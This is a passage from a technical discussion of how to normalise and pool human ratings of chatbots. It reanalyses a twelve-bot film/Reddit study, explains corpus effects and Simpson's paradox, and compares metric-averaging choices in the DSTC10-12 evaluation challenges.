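Researchers can go further and delete unusual ratings. To train an automatic metric, Liang and colleagues replaced each Alexa user's rating with the average for similar conversations, then removed ratings they identified as noise. The metric picked the same chat as the experts in 89.2% of test pairs. This is a good result if the goal is to match experts' judgement, but it can't show that the deleted ratings were mistakes, because the test didn't measure agreement with users.

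Petrova and colleagues kept the differences between groups instead. Their model gives each chatbot an overall level of skill and adds adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. It shrinks a group's adjustments towards 0 when there is little evidence for them, much as Kulikov and Miller's method does for individual raters. It then weights each group by its share of the population in census data.

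Which bot scores higher overall can depend on how much weight each age group gets. In an invented example, people under 55 give Bot A a 6 and Bot B a 5, while older people give Bot A a 4 and Bot B a 5.5.

| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters: 80% under 55 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Users: 50% under 55 | 5.0 | 5.25 |

If the raters as a group prefer Bot A but the intended users would prefer Bot B, converting each rater's scores to z-scores would not reveal the mismatch. Z-scores correct for differences in how raters use the scale, but here the raters' preferences differ from the users'.

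Weighting works only for characteristics that the team has recorded, and it can't help if a group is missing altogether. The HUMAINE model also has a single tie tendency for each question, shared by all age groups. If older people want a larger difference before naming a winner, their extra ties will appear in the model as weaker preferences. A team could test this by showing people of all ages a few pairs with an obvious difference in quality. If older participants still call more ties, part of the age gap comes from how they use the answer options.

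## A reanalysis across two training corpora: what normalisation removes and what it hides

Correcting scores for harsh and lenient raters does not correct for differences in the bots' training text. A bot trained on Reddit posts may get higher ratings than one trained on film scripts, and a new method or metric can then look good merely because it is associated with the higher-rated text. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained six bot designs on both kinds of text and had people rate all twelve bots with the same questionnaire. We can use their published averages to measure the corpus effect, remove it and see what else disappears.

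### Twelve bots and 565 ratings

The six designs are three architectures, each trained with and without EI, the method under test. Each architecture has one network that reads a message, a second that keeps track of the conversation and a third that writes the reply. HRED is the basic version, VHRED adds a random element to each message, and VHCR adds another that stays the same for the whole conversation. EI trains the second network to also predict the output of two existing models, one for emotion and one for sentence meaning.

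Mechanical Turk workers and people at the researchers' institution chatted with the bots for an average of 5.4 replies and gave 565 ratings on the five seven-point items. Each bot received between 36 and 56 ratings.

The table shows the average quality rating, the sum of all five average ratings and two automatic metrics. The embedding average measures how similar a bot's reply is to a human's, by representing each word as a list of numbers and averaging these over each reply. Perplexity measures how badly a bot predicts the human's reply, so lower is better.

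| Training text | Bot | Quality | Sum of five items | Embedding average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | HRED | 2.18 | 13.80 | 0.471 | 52.3 |
| Film | HRED with EI | 2.35 | 14.04 | 0.560 | 47.6 |
| Film | VHRED | 2.02 | 13.70 | 0.539 | 49.4 |
| Film | VHRED with EI | 2.33 | 15.72 | 0.545 | 50.5 |
| Film | VHCR | 2.13 | 13.10 | 0.532 | 61.0 |
| Film | VHCR with EI | 2.55 | 16.05 | 0.588 | 49.2 |
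| **Film** | **Mean** | **2.26** | **14.40** | **0.539** | **51.7** |
| Reddit | HRED | 2.53 | 15.78 | 0.649 | 41.7 |
| Reddit | HRED with EI | 2.71 | 16.70 | 0.651 | 41.2 |
| Reddit | VHRED | 2.69 | 17.42 | 0.635 | 36.2 |
| Reddit | VHRED with EI | 2.86 | 18.16 | 0.636 | 35.5 |
| Reddit | VHCR | 2.62 | 16.03 | 0.619 | 36.7 |
| Reddit | VHCR with EI | 2.69 | 17.21 | 0.639 | 37.2 |
| **Reddit** | **Mean** | **2.68** | **16.88** | **0.638** | **38.1** |

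The training corpus affected the ratings more than the training method did. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran an analysis of variance on the sum of the five ratings and found F values of 30.8 for the corpus and 9.0 for EI, with no significant difference between the architectures. F compares the variation associated with a factor to the random variation between ratings. For a factor with two levels, the square root of F is the difference between the two means in standard errors, so the two corpora were about 5.5 standard errors apart, and bots trained with and without EI were 3 apart. Bots trained on Reddit scored 2.5 points higher than those trained on the other corpus, on a sum that can range from 5 to 35, and EI added 1.3 points.

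The effect of EI was easier to isolate on Reddit than on film dialogue. The film bots without EI used settings from earlier papers, including beam search with five candidate replies. The film bots with EI, some of which were also larger networks, tracked only one candidate, as did all the Reddit bots. EI raised the sum by 1.7 points on film dialogue and by 0.9 on Reddit, where the other settings were nearly the same with and without EI. The standard error was roughly 0.6 in each corpus, so only the gain on film dialogue is clearly larger than chance, and the other settings may have caused part of it. Those settings can't explain the whole gap between the corpora, because Reddit still leads by 2.1 points among the bots with EI.

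Some raters gave much higher average scores than others, so the researchers also normalised the ratings by annotator. They did this only for people who had given at least ten ratings, which left 301 ratings. These came from at most 30 people, so a small group gave more than half of all the ratings. The bots with EI still had higher averages. Normalising by annotator does not remove the corpus effect if each person rates bots of both kinds.

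The static test avoided the corpus effect because workers compared each EI bot only with its own baseline, never a film bot with a Reddit bot. But the workers hardly agreed with each other: the median kappa between two workers was 0.176 for film dialogue and 0.120 for Reddit. They called between 27% and 39% of the quality comparisons ties. EI won more comparisons than it lost in all six pairs of bots, though in one pair the margin was only 36.9% to 36.6%.

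### Three ways to normalise within a corpus

Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not report scores normalised by corpus. The normalised figures and correlations that follow are own calculations from their published averages.

Centring subtracts the corpus mean from each bot's score:

centred score = score − corpus mean

A z-score also divides by the corpus's standard deviation:

z-score = (score − corpus mean) / corpus standard deviation

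Min–max scaling places the lowest bot in the corpus at 0 and the highest at 1:

scaled score = (score − corpus minimum) / (corpus maximum − corpus minimum)

Centring keeps the original rating units, so a difference of 0.3 between two bots from the same corpus is still 0.3. The other two methods stretch or shrink the differences until both corpora have the same spread. Min–max scaling measures that spread using only the highest- and lowest-scoring bots, so one outlier can change the other bots' scaled scores.

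These methods can reveal where a bot is weaker than others trained on the same text. The table shows the Reddit version of VHCR without EI.

| Item | Score | Mean of all 12 bots | Centred within Reddit | Z-score | Min–max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.62 | 2.47 | −0.07 | −0.68 | 0.26 |
| Fluency | 3.92 | 3.98 | −0.44 | −1.69 | 0 |
| Diversity | 4.44 | 3.90 | +0.21 | +0.37 | 0.64 |
| Relatedness | 2.08 | 2.43 | −0.41 | −1.82 | 0 |
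| Empathy | 2.97 | 2.85 | −0.15 | −1.03 | 0 |

One bot trained on Reddit looks ordinary in fluency when compared with all twelve bots, but Reddit bots were generally fluent, and it was the least fluent of the six. A developer who has already decided to train on Reddit would learn more from the centred score than from the raw one.

The scaled scores are easy to overinterpret. Min–max scaling gives the bot 0 for empathy, which readers could mistake for complete failure, but the bot is only 0.15 points below the Reddit mean and its score has a 90% margin of error of 0.43. The fluency gap is about as large as its margin of 0.43, and only the relatedness gap is clearly larger than its margin of 0.30. Five items and twelve bots give 60 scores, so a few would stand out by chance.

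### Does a metric follow quality or the corpus?

Normalising also helps to check an automatic metric. Developers want a metric that predicts which of their bots people will prefer, but a high correlation with human ratings across bots from several corpora may only reflect the metric's ability to distinguish the corpora.

| | Embedding average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve bots | 0.87 | −0.85 |
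| Six film bots | 0.62 | −0.41 |
| Six Reddit bots | −0.06 | −0.58 |
| All twelve, centred within each corpus | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| All twelve, z-scored within each corpus | 0.28 | −0.49 |

The figures are Pearson correlations with average quality, so for perplexity a strong negative value is good. For the embedding average, the film bots' differences from their two means have products that sum to 0.0226, and their squares sum to 0.1750 for quality and 0.00755 for the metric. The correlation is 0.0226 / √(0.1750 × 0.00755), or 0.62. For the Reddit bots, the products sum to −0.0004 and the squares to 0.0629 and 0.00066, which gives −0.06. Centring amounts to adding up these sums before dividing:

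(0.0226 − 0.0004) / √(0.2378 × 0.00822) = 0.50

The film bots largely determine this result because they vary far more on the embedding average than the Reddit bots do. Z-scoring gives both groups the same weight, so with six bots in each it produces the average of 0.62 and −0.06, which is 0.28. Min–max scaling also gives 0.28.

A fake metric that gives every film bot a 0 and every Reddit bot a 1 records only which corpus each bot was trained on. Its correlation with quality is still 0.83, almost as high as the embedding average's 0.87. About 85% of the covariance behind the 0.87 comes from the gap between the two corpora.

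Machine translation researchers use deliberately uninformed metrics of this kind. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, call them sentinel metrics and warn that some of the best real metrics may rely on spurious correlations in their training data. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, tested a sentinel that was given only the source text. Its correlation with human scores was 0.262 when all the translations were pooled, which placed it 13th of 26 metrics and well ahead of BLEU. The pooled correlation was possible because some texts are harder to translate than others, but the correlation among translations of the same text was 0.

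Dilanni and Deutsch also compared two corrections that work like centring and z-scoring. The first, which they recommend, correlates the differences between translations of the same text. The second averages the correlations for each text, which can turn a small difference into an extreme score, as z-scoring by rater can. In their simulations, the first was less affected than the second by random noise but more affected by a single very inaccurate score. *PoE* (2022) takes the second approach for chatbots by averaging a metric's rank correlations over separate rating datasets.

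For the twelve bots, centring is also easier to defend than z-scoring. The Reddit bots' embedding averages all lie between 0.619 and 0.651, and z-scoring scales up these differences to match the much larger ones among the film bots.

### Six bots are very few

The correlations within each corpus are extremely uncertain. The six film bots give a correlation of 0.62, which is compatible with a true value from about −0.39 to 0.95. The Reddit bots give −0.06, with a range of −0.83 to 0.79. The film correlation falls to 0.30 if VHCR with EI is left out and rises to 0.89 if plain HRED is left out.

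The bots may also have differed too little in quality for a metric to track. The standard error of one bot's quality rating is about 0.2 points, so even six equally good bots would get averages that differ by about that much. The averages have a sample standard deviation of 0.19 among the film bots and 0.11 among the Reddit bots. Even a perfect metric could correlate weakly with differences that are mostly random.

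The Reddit bots also have nearly equal embedding averages. A line fitted to the film bots has a slope of 3.0, so an embedding average 0.1 higher goes with a quality rating 0.3 points higher. For the Reddit bots the slope is −0.6, but its standard error is 5.7, so the true slope could easily be the same as for the film bots. If it is, the Reddit bots with the highest and lowest embedding averages should differ in quality by about 0.1 points, too little for this study to detect. The reanalysis therefore removes most of the evidence that the embedding average works, but it doesn't show that it fails.

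Studies in other fields have found similar drops. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes translation metrics whose correlations with human judgement reached 0.9 across many systems but fell markedly among the few best. According to *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024), the summarisation metric ROUGE-1 has a near-zero correlation with human judgements among systems with very close scores. A corpus effect isn't needed to explain either drop. To tell the two explanations apart, a team needs several bots of clearly different quality within each corpus.

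### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a trend in a whole population reverses in every group within it. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), Blyth named the paradox in a 1972 paper, after Edward Simpson's work of 1951. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with simplified figures based on admissions to Berkeley's graduate school. Overall, 84% of men and 78% of women got in, but the rates were 91% for men and 97% for women in faculty A, and 20% and 33% in faculty B. Women had the lower overall rate because a larger share of them applied to faculty B, which rejected most applicants.

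The training corpora correspond to the faculties here. The correlation between the embedding average and quality shrinks within the film group and disappears within the Reddit group, but it does not reverse in both, so it is not a full case of the paradox. The correlation between the embedding average and diversity comes closer, because it reverses in one group. It is 0.51 both across all twelve bots and among the film bots, but −0.69 among the Reddit bots. The two Reddit HRED bots have the highest embedding averages and the lowest diversity ratings, perhaps because bland replies are moderately similar to almost anything. The Reddit correlation is again based on only six bots.

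Splitting the data can still give the wrong answer. Kievit and colleagues point out that even the Berkeley figures for each faculty are compatible with bias against women or against men, depending on how the admissions came about. For chatbots, we need to know how the corpus affects each measure. The embedding average compares a bot's reply with a human reply, which seems to have come from the corpus the bot was trained on. If Reddit replies are easier to approximate than film lines, Reddit bots will score higher even if they are no better. Perplexity has the same problem, since some texts are easier to predict. The live ratings avoid it because the users wrote their own messages.

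This is a good reason to remove the corpus level when checking the metric, but a much weaker reason to remove it from the ratings when comparing the bots.

### Would the self-play metric pass?

Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed their own metric as a cheap replacement for live ratings. Each bot held 100 ten-turn conversations with itself, and a formula combined measures such as positive emotion, similarity between successive messages and the number of questions. For each bot, they fitted the formula's weights to people's quality ratings of the other eleven. They report that the metric's correlation with the bots' average ratings was above 0.7 for all five items and above 0.8 for empathy. Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems*, later described a trend towards replacing human ratings with self-play and bot-to-bot chat.

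The paper compares its new metric's correlation of 0.7 with correlations below 0.5 for earlier metrics. But across the twelve bots, the correlation with quality is 0.87 for the embedding average and −0.85 for perplexity. The researchers seem to have calculated the earlier metrics' correlations from single conversations and the new metric's from whole-bot averages. Quality ratings of the same bot have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, while the bots' averages differ by only about 0.25. A metric that gives each bot one fixed value therefore can't correlate above roughly 0.2 with single ratings. When the correlations are calculated the same way, the new metric doesn't seem to predict quality better than the old ones.

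Fitting the weights without the bot being tested is sensible, but it does not rule out a corpus effect. When the researchers left out one Reddit bot, the other five were still in the data, so the weights could reflect whatever distinguishes Reddit bots from film bots. Some of these differences would show up in self-play. With the plain film HRED, 19% of pairs of self-play conversations shared three identical turns in a row, compared with 2% for its Reddit version. A stricter test would fit the weights on film bots only and predict the ratings of Reddit bots, then do the reverse.

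The paper doesn't report a self-play score for each bot, so we can't calculate the score's correlation within each corpus. But we can use whether each bot was trained on film or Reddit data to identify which reported results a corpus effect alone can't explain.

| Item | Correlation of the label with the ratings | Reported for self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.88 | Above 0.8 |
| Quality | 0.83 | Above 0.7 |
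| Fluency | 0.68 | Above 0.7 |
| Diversity | 0.47 | Above 0.7 |
| Relatedness | 0.31 | Above 0.7 |

For quality and empathy, the label does about as well as self-play, so the reported correlations could come entirely from the corpora. For relatedness, they can't. If the label has a correlation of b with an item and a metric has a higher correlation of r, the metric's correlation after centring must be at least

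√((r² − b²) / (1 − b²))

With r = 0.7 and b = 0.31, that is 0.66, and for diversity it is 0.59. If the reported figures are right, the self-play metric followed real differences in ratings within the corpora, at least for these two items. With twelve bots, a correlation of 0.7 is still compatible with a true value as low as 0.2, but this is better evidence than the quality result the paper emphasises.

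One reviewer of Ghandeharioun and colleagues' paper also pointed out that a bot could score well in self-play by ignoring the conversation and reciting human exchanges from its training data. The same reviewer noted that the paper compares a kappa between raters in the static test with a Pearson correlation for self-play, although the two measure different things. Another reviewer objected to proposing a new training method and a new evaluation method together, because each then helps to justify the other. The live ratings partly address this objection, since people also preferred the bots with EI.

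### When the gap is real

The strong case against normalising is that Reddit-trained bots may be better. Film scripts are a poor model for small talk with a stranger, and the film conversations had a median length of three utterances, compared with seven on Reddit. Centring removes the difference in ratings between the two groups of bots, which a developer needs when choosing training data.

Ranking the twelve bots by centred quality would put the film version of VHCR with EI first, at +0.29, ahead of the Reddit version of VHRED with EI, at +0.18. But people rated the Reddit bot higher, at 2.86 compared with 2.55 for the film bot. A team that chose the bot with the best centred score would release the best of the film bots, which were the weaker group.

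Normalising each item separately also hides how the corpora differ. Reddit bots score 0.76 points higher on fluency, 0.64 on diversity, 0.53 on empathy and 0.42 on quality, but only 0.13 higher on relatedness. Training on Reddit seems to have made the bots' language better and warmer but done little to help them follow what the user wrote. Centring removes this pattern by setting both groups' means to 0 on every item.

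Comparing one film corpus with one Reddit corpus can't show that forum posts are better training text in general. The film data might have been smaller or less clean, and the film bots without EI used different settings. These are reasons to be careful about what caused the gap, but subtracting the gap doesn't make its cause clearer.

Normalising also leaves some effects of the corpus in place. EI raised VHRED's diversity rating on film dialogue from 3.57 to 4.39 but lowered it on Reddit from 5.00 to 4.71. The effect of EI therefore depends on the corpus, which statisticians call an interaction. Centring subtracts 3.59 from both film scores and 4.22 from both Reddit scores, so EI still adds 0.82 on film dialogue and takes away 0.29 on Reddit. The average of these two effects, about +0.26, describes neither corpus.

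This interaction is about 2.3 times its standard error, but it is one of 15 such comparisons (three architectures and five items), so it could be due to chance. The film bots with and without EI also differed in beam search and other settings, which could affect how varied their replies were. Testing whether EI itself works differently on the two corpora would require a new film baseline with matching settings.

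### Corpus as a term in a regression

Instead of removing the corpus level first, a team can estimate it together with the metric's effect:

quality = starting level + b × metric + c × corpus

Corpus is 0 for film and 1 for Reddit. The coefficient b equals the slope after centring, but the regression also gives the remaining gap between the corpora, c, and the uncertainty of both. For the embedding average, b is 2.7 with a standard error of 1.6, and c is 0.16 with a standard error of 0.17. Neither is clearly different from 0, because nearly all the bots with high embedding averages are Reddit bots and the data can't separate differences in embedding average from differences between the corpora.

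The embedding average alone accounts for 75% of the variation in quality, the corpus alone for 69%, and both together for 77%. The metric adds only 8 percentage points to what the corpus label explains, so the 75% figure is misleading on its own.

Medical researchers use the same idea when they measure each patient several times. *Longitudinal multi-omics of host–microbe dynamics in prediabetes* gave each person a separate starting level but assumed a common slope, citing Simpson's paradox. A common slope is a strong assumption for chatbots, because a metric might work on one kind of text and not on another. Adding an interaction between metric and corpus would test it, but with six bots in each group the test has little chance of detecting a difference in slope.

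### Anchor bots

When the corpora are separate rating campaigns, a regression can't distinguish worse bots in the second group from stricter raters. Teams can separate the two with an anchor bot, an unchanged bot that people rate in every campaign. If the anchor scores 4.0 in the first campaign and 3.5 in the second, half a point of any drop in the other bots' scores probably comes from the raters or the procedure, so the team adds 0.5 to all the second campaign's scores. Centring would also remove the half point, but it would remove any real improvement in the bots too.

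An anchor doesn't help with differences in training corpora, which lie in the bots themselves. People rated all twelve bots in the same study, so comparing them didn't require an anchor.

Later work on the same platform shows how noisy the correction can be. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) used the same five items to rate new bots and included VHRED with and without EI for comparison. Their reported settings for plain VHRED match those of the 2019 Reddit bot, but they don't say whether it was the same trained copy.

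| Sum of five items | 2019 study of twelve bots | 2020 paper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHRED | 17.4 (36 ratings) | 16.0 (40 ratings) | −1.4 |
| VHRED with EI | 18.2 (44 ratings) | 18.6 (45 ratings) | +0.4 |

A team would add 1.4 points to the 2020 scores if it used the first bot as the anchor, and subtract 0.4 if it used the second. Each change has a standard error of about 1.2 or 1.3 points, so the two results don't contradict each other, but neither is precise enough to adjust for anything smaller than the gap between film and Reddit. Each campaign would need about 225 ratings of the anchor to bring the standard error down to half a point. Those ratings are better spread over several anchors, weak and strong, because a change in procedure may not affect all bots equally. Most of the plain VHRED's drop was in diversity, which fell from 5.00 to 4.05. People in the 2020 study had to chat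 for at least six turns instead of three, which gave them more time to notice repetition.

Campaigns are also worth checking for shared ratings before they are combined. Five other bots in the 2020 paper's appendix have exactly the same average ratings as in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), which collected 718 ratings from 90 workers. Pooling the two papers would count those bots' ratings twice.

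### Reporting both versions

Raw and normalised results measure different things, so a paper can report both without contradiction. For the twelve bots, raw quality shows which bot people liked most, and centred quality shows which designs did well given their training text. A metric's overall correlation should appear alongside its correlation within each corpus, the number of bots in each, and the correlation for a plain corpus label. Few readers would take the embedding average's 0.87 as strong support for that metric if they also saw the label's 0.83.

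If there is room for only one version, the raw averages, with the number of ratings and the spread for each bot, are more useful. Readers can calculate any normalised score from these figures, but they can't recover the raw averages from z-scores alone. *Way Off-Policy* published its five ratings in their original points but converted users' upvotes and downvotes to z-scores. Other researchers can therefore compare the ratings with those from a later campaign, but they can compare a vote score of 0.128 only with the scores of other bots in the same study.

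## Tests on many rating datasets: comparing automatic metrics with human scores

Researchers test an automatic metric by running it on replies or conversations that people have already rated, then correlating the two sets of scores. A rating dataset therefore stays in use long after its bots are out of date. One dataset covers only a few bots and one pool of workers, so researchers combine several. Because the datasets differ in their rating scales, workers, bots and definitions, a metric can get a high correlation just by separating the datasets, much as the embedding average did by separating Reddit bots from film bots.

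### Metrics and their home datasets

By 2021, many chatbot metrics had been published, but their correlations with human scores came from different datasets, so nobody could compare them fairly. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) ran 23 metrics on ten datasets and concluded that most metrics did best on the data their developers had used.

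The table shows four metrics that share a name with the dataset published alongside them. The figures are Spearman correlations for single replies, with each metric's home dataset in bold. (USR and GRADE came with several datasets, of which the table uses one each.)

| Metric | USR data | GRADE data | HolisticEval data | FED data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | **0.42** | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.70 | 0.12 |
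| HolisticEval | −0.12 | −0.01 | **0.76** | 0.13 |
| FED | −0.14 | −0.07 | 0.51 | **0.10** |

In the first three columns, each dataset's own metric beats every other metric in the study. But USR and GRADE both did better on HolisticEval's data than on their own, so that dataset is probably easier for any metric. A metric's rank within a dataset is therefore a fairer basis for comparison across datasets than its correlation with human scores. GRADE ranked first on the GRADE data in the table but 14th of 22 on USR's data.

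HolisticEval's sharp drop in performance on other datasets looks worse than it is. Workers had rated its home dataset only for coherence, and Yeh and colleagues seem to have used the metric's coherence score there. On the other datasets, they averaged its three scores to predict overall quality. The metric also predicted coherence poorly on the FED data, perhaps because the two datasets define coherence differently. Nobody can check this because HolisticEval's exact instructions to raters are not public.

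Yeh and colleagues suggest several reasons why metrics do better on their inventors' own datasets. Inventors may train a metric on similar text, design it around faults they noticed in the data, or tune its settings on it. Results also depend on which bots wrote the replies. METEOR, a relative of BLEU that also matches word stems and synonyms, came second on USR's data with 0.39 but reached only 0.01 on one of GRADE's datasets. The USR bots were simpler, and a simple bot's bad replies often contain irrelevant words, which a word-matching metric can detect.

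A metric's correlation with human ratings can be quite different for whole bots than for single conversations. On a dataset with 20 bots, the metric FlowScore correlated at 0.14 with ratings of single conversations but at 0.90 with the bots' average ratings. Two of GRADE's datasets contain only two bots each, so every metric's correlation across bots was exactly 1 or −1, and GRADE's own was −1 on one of them.

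### Fourteen datasets and two kinds of average

The Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC) is a series of competitions for dialogue researchers. For its tenth edition, Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues gave the teams 14 rating datasets for developing their metrics and kept five others hidden for the final test (*Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*, 2021). Five of the 14 illustrate how much the datasets differ.

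| Dataset | Size | Scale | Raters | Replies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter-DSTC6 | 40,000 replies | 1–5 | Ten crowdworkers per reply | Early neural bots |
| Empathetic-GRADE | 300 replies | 1–5 | Eight to ten crowdworkers per reply | Somewhat stronger bots |
| Persona-USR | 300 replies | 0–1, 1–3 or 1–5, depending on the item | Three dialogue researchers | Early neural bots |
| Persona-See | 3,316 chats | Mostly 1–4 | The person who had the chat | Early neural bots and people |
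| FED-Dial | 125 chats | Mostly three steps | Five people per chat | Meena, Mitsuku and people |

The organisers avoided the problem of mixed scales by calculating a separate correlation for each dimension of each dataset and then averaging. They gave every dataset equal weight in the development data, so a dataset of 125 chats counted as much as one of 40,000 replies, but gave every dimension equal weight in the test data. Two of the five test datasets had four dimensions each and the other three had one, so those two accounted for eight of the 11 correlations.

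The choice decided who won.

| Team | Official average (each dimension counts equally) | Average if each dataset counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Team 5 | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Team 8 | 0.282 | 0.261 |
| Team 1 | 0.278 | 0.306 |

Both averages are valid, but averaging over dimensions favours a metric that handles many qualities in two collections, while averaging over datasets favours one that works in many settings.

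Most teams did worse on the hidden datasets, with Team 5, for example, falling from 0.39 to 0.30. The organisers' simple metric rose from 0.14 to 0.18, so harder data can't be the whole explanation. The teams had probably fitted their metrics to the development datasets. Team 7 led the development phase with 0.52 but then got 0.02, with correlations close to zero on all five test datasets. The cause could be extreme overfitting or a technical mistake, such as submitting scores in the wrong order.

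### Two scales in one list

The method changed in the next edition. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which teams scored 2,105 reworded English replies on four dimensions. The organisers calculated a Spearman correlation for each dimension and averaged the four. They don't mention calculating correlations separately for each source of replies.

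After the competition, Plátek, Hudeček and colleagues (2023) found in *Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat* that nobody had normalised the human scores, which ran from 0 to 1 in two datasets, ESL and NCM, and from 1 to 5 in the others. DSTC10 had used the same two datasets without a problem, because a rank correlation within one dataset doesn't depend on the range.

Plátek and colleagues came second by prompting ChatGPT with similar replies that people had already rated. The table shows how well this system predicted human scores in each part of the test data.

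| Replies | Appropriateness | Relevance | Content richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| BlenderBot 3 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| DSTC10, persona | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| DSTC10, topical | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ESL | 0.20 | – | – |
| NCM | 0.06 | – | – |

The correlations for the pooled data are higher than most of those for its separate parts. Differences in rating range can't explain all of this. ESL and NCM have scores only for appropriateness, so all the content richness scores ran from 1 to 5, yet the pooled correlation for content richness is still higher than in any single part of the data. The system's scores evidently reflected which source a reply came from, and some sources had better replies.

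Plátek and colleagues conclude that such systems can compare whole chatbots but can't judge single replies, especially from strong bots. The figures are consistent with this, but splitting the data by bot is a very strict test. The ratings of ChatGPT, GPT-3 and BlenderBot 3 came from one campaign, so the gaps between those three bots are real differences that a good metric should detect, unlike the gap between a win ratio in NCM and a 1–5 rating.

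Mixed ranges also hurt the performance of another of the team's systems, a small neural network that learned to predict scores from the development data. Some of its training scores ran from 0 to 2.2 instead of 1 to 5, and the team blames this mistake for the network's low average correlation of 0.17.

### How pooling can reward the wrong metric

In this invented example, dataset A uses a 1–5 scale and dataset B a 0–1 scale. Metric P ranks the replies correctly within each dataset, while metric Q reverses both rankings.

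| Dataset | People's score | Metric P | Metric Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30 | 90 |
| A | 3 | 50 | 80 |
| A | 4 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 0.3 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 0.6 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 0.9 | 80 | 10 |

Within each dataset, metric P has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the human scores, and metric Q has a correlation of −1. Pooling the six raw human scores lowers P's correlation to 0.20 and raises Q's to 0.54. The rating scale makes every human score in B lower than every human score in A, and Q happens to give the replies in B low scores.

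Rescaling B to the 1–5 scale (multiplying by 4 and adding 1) gives 2.2, 3.4 and 4.6. The pooled correlations are then 1 for P and −0.71 for Q. This works only because the example assumes that 0.6 on B's original scale means the same as 3.4 on the 1–5 scale.

That assumption fails in the real data. The ESL and NCM scores are win ratios, which show how often people preferred a reply to its rivals. A reply that wins half of its comparisons would get a 3 after rescaling. Workers using a 1–5 scale might have given the same reply a 1 if its rivals were nonsense, or a 5 if they were excellent. Rescaling matches the ends of the two scales but can't recover how good the rivals were.

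Scores from two datasets may not be comparable even if both use a 1–5 scale. Workers may have rated relevance in one and overall quality in the other, or one group may have rated more harshly. If some of the same replies appear in both datasets, a researcher can check for such differences by comparing the scores those replies received.

### Pooling or averaging

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
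| Pool the raw scores | A given score means the same in every dataset |
| Stretch every scale to the same range, then pool | The ends of the scales mean the same, and the steps between them match |
| Convert to z-scores within each dataset, then pool | The datasets have equally good replies on average and an equal spread of quality |
| Correlate within each dataset, then average | Differences between datasets don't matter for the question, and each dataset has enough replies of varying quality |

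Averaging within-dataset correlations is the safest choice when the scales or raters differ. The average doesn't show whether a metric can tell a strong bot in one dataset from a weak one in another, but that comparison isn't trustworthy without shared raters or replies.

Correlations are awkward to average because their uncertainty depends on their size. Near 1, a correlation has little room to move upwards. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale to correct for this:

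z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Fisher's z, which is unrelated to z-scores, has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent replies, whatever the correlation is. This approximation is accurate enough for Pearson correlations but rougher for Spearman. Researchers convert each correlation to z, average the z values, and convert the average back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1). They weight each z by n − 3 to give more precise results more influence.

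Suppose a metric's correlation with human scores is 0.8 in a dataset of 23 replies and 0.2 in one of 203. The plain average is 0.50. The Fisher z values are 1.10 and 0.20, and their unweighted average converts back to a correlation of 0.57. Weighting them by the number of replies minus three (20 and 200) gives 0.28, so the weights change the result much more than the transformation does. Weighting by size is best if the metric works equally well everywhere and the datasets differ only by chance. If the metric really works better on some kinds of conversation, the weighted average mostly describes the largest dataset, and the two separate correlations are more informative than any average.

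The seven appropriateness correlations in the DSTC11 table have a plain average of 0.28 and an unweighted Fisher average of 0.32, compared with 0.49 after pooling. The 0.80 for the DSTC10 persona replies raises both averages considerably. It probably comes from few replies, since all the older datasets together supplied only 404 of the 2,105 replies.

Another part of DSTC11 shows how much a tiny dataset can distort an equal-weight average. The organisers evaluated metrics for whole conversations in English, Chinese and Spanish, and averaged the results across the three languages. The Spanish test set had only three conversations. The winning team and the organisers' baseline both scored 0.808 on it, and Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues warn that the Spanish results are not significant. Excluding Spanish does not change the winner, but it lowers the baseline's average from 0.50 to 0.35 and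 the winner's from 0.69 to 0.62.

### DSTC12: a best result of 0.168

Mendonça and colleagues organised the twelfth edition, in which teams had to score whole conversations on ten dimensions. Teams had 185 conversations for developing their metrics, and the organisers tested the metrics on 120 newer conversations with six chatbots. Undergraduates held and rated the conversations. Teams could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

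The organisers' own baseline, a prompted Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average correlation with human scores, at 0.168. The two competing teams reached 0.150 and 0.136. On overall quality alone, all three had higher correlations, between 0.31 and 0.38.

Even 0.168 overstates the agreement with human scores. The organisers averaged the sizes of the correlations and ignored their signs, because some teams might have reversed a scale by mistake. A metric that consistently rated skilled chatbots as unskilled would therefore have benefited. With signs included, the baseline's average is 0.12, and Team 1 (0.06) and Team 2 (0.09) swap second and third place. Ignoring signs also means that random scores would average about 0.07 with 120 conversations, rather than zero.

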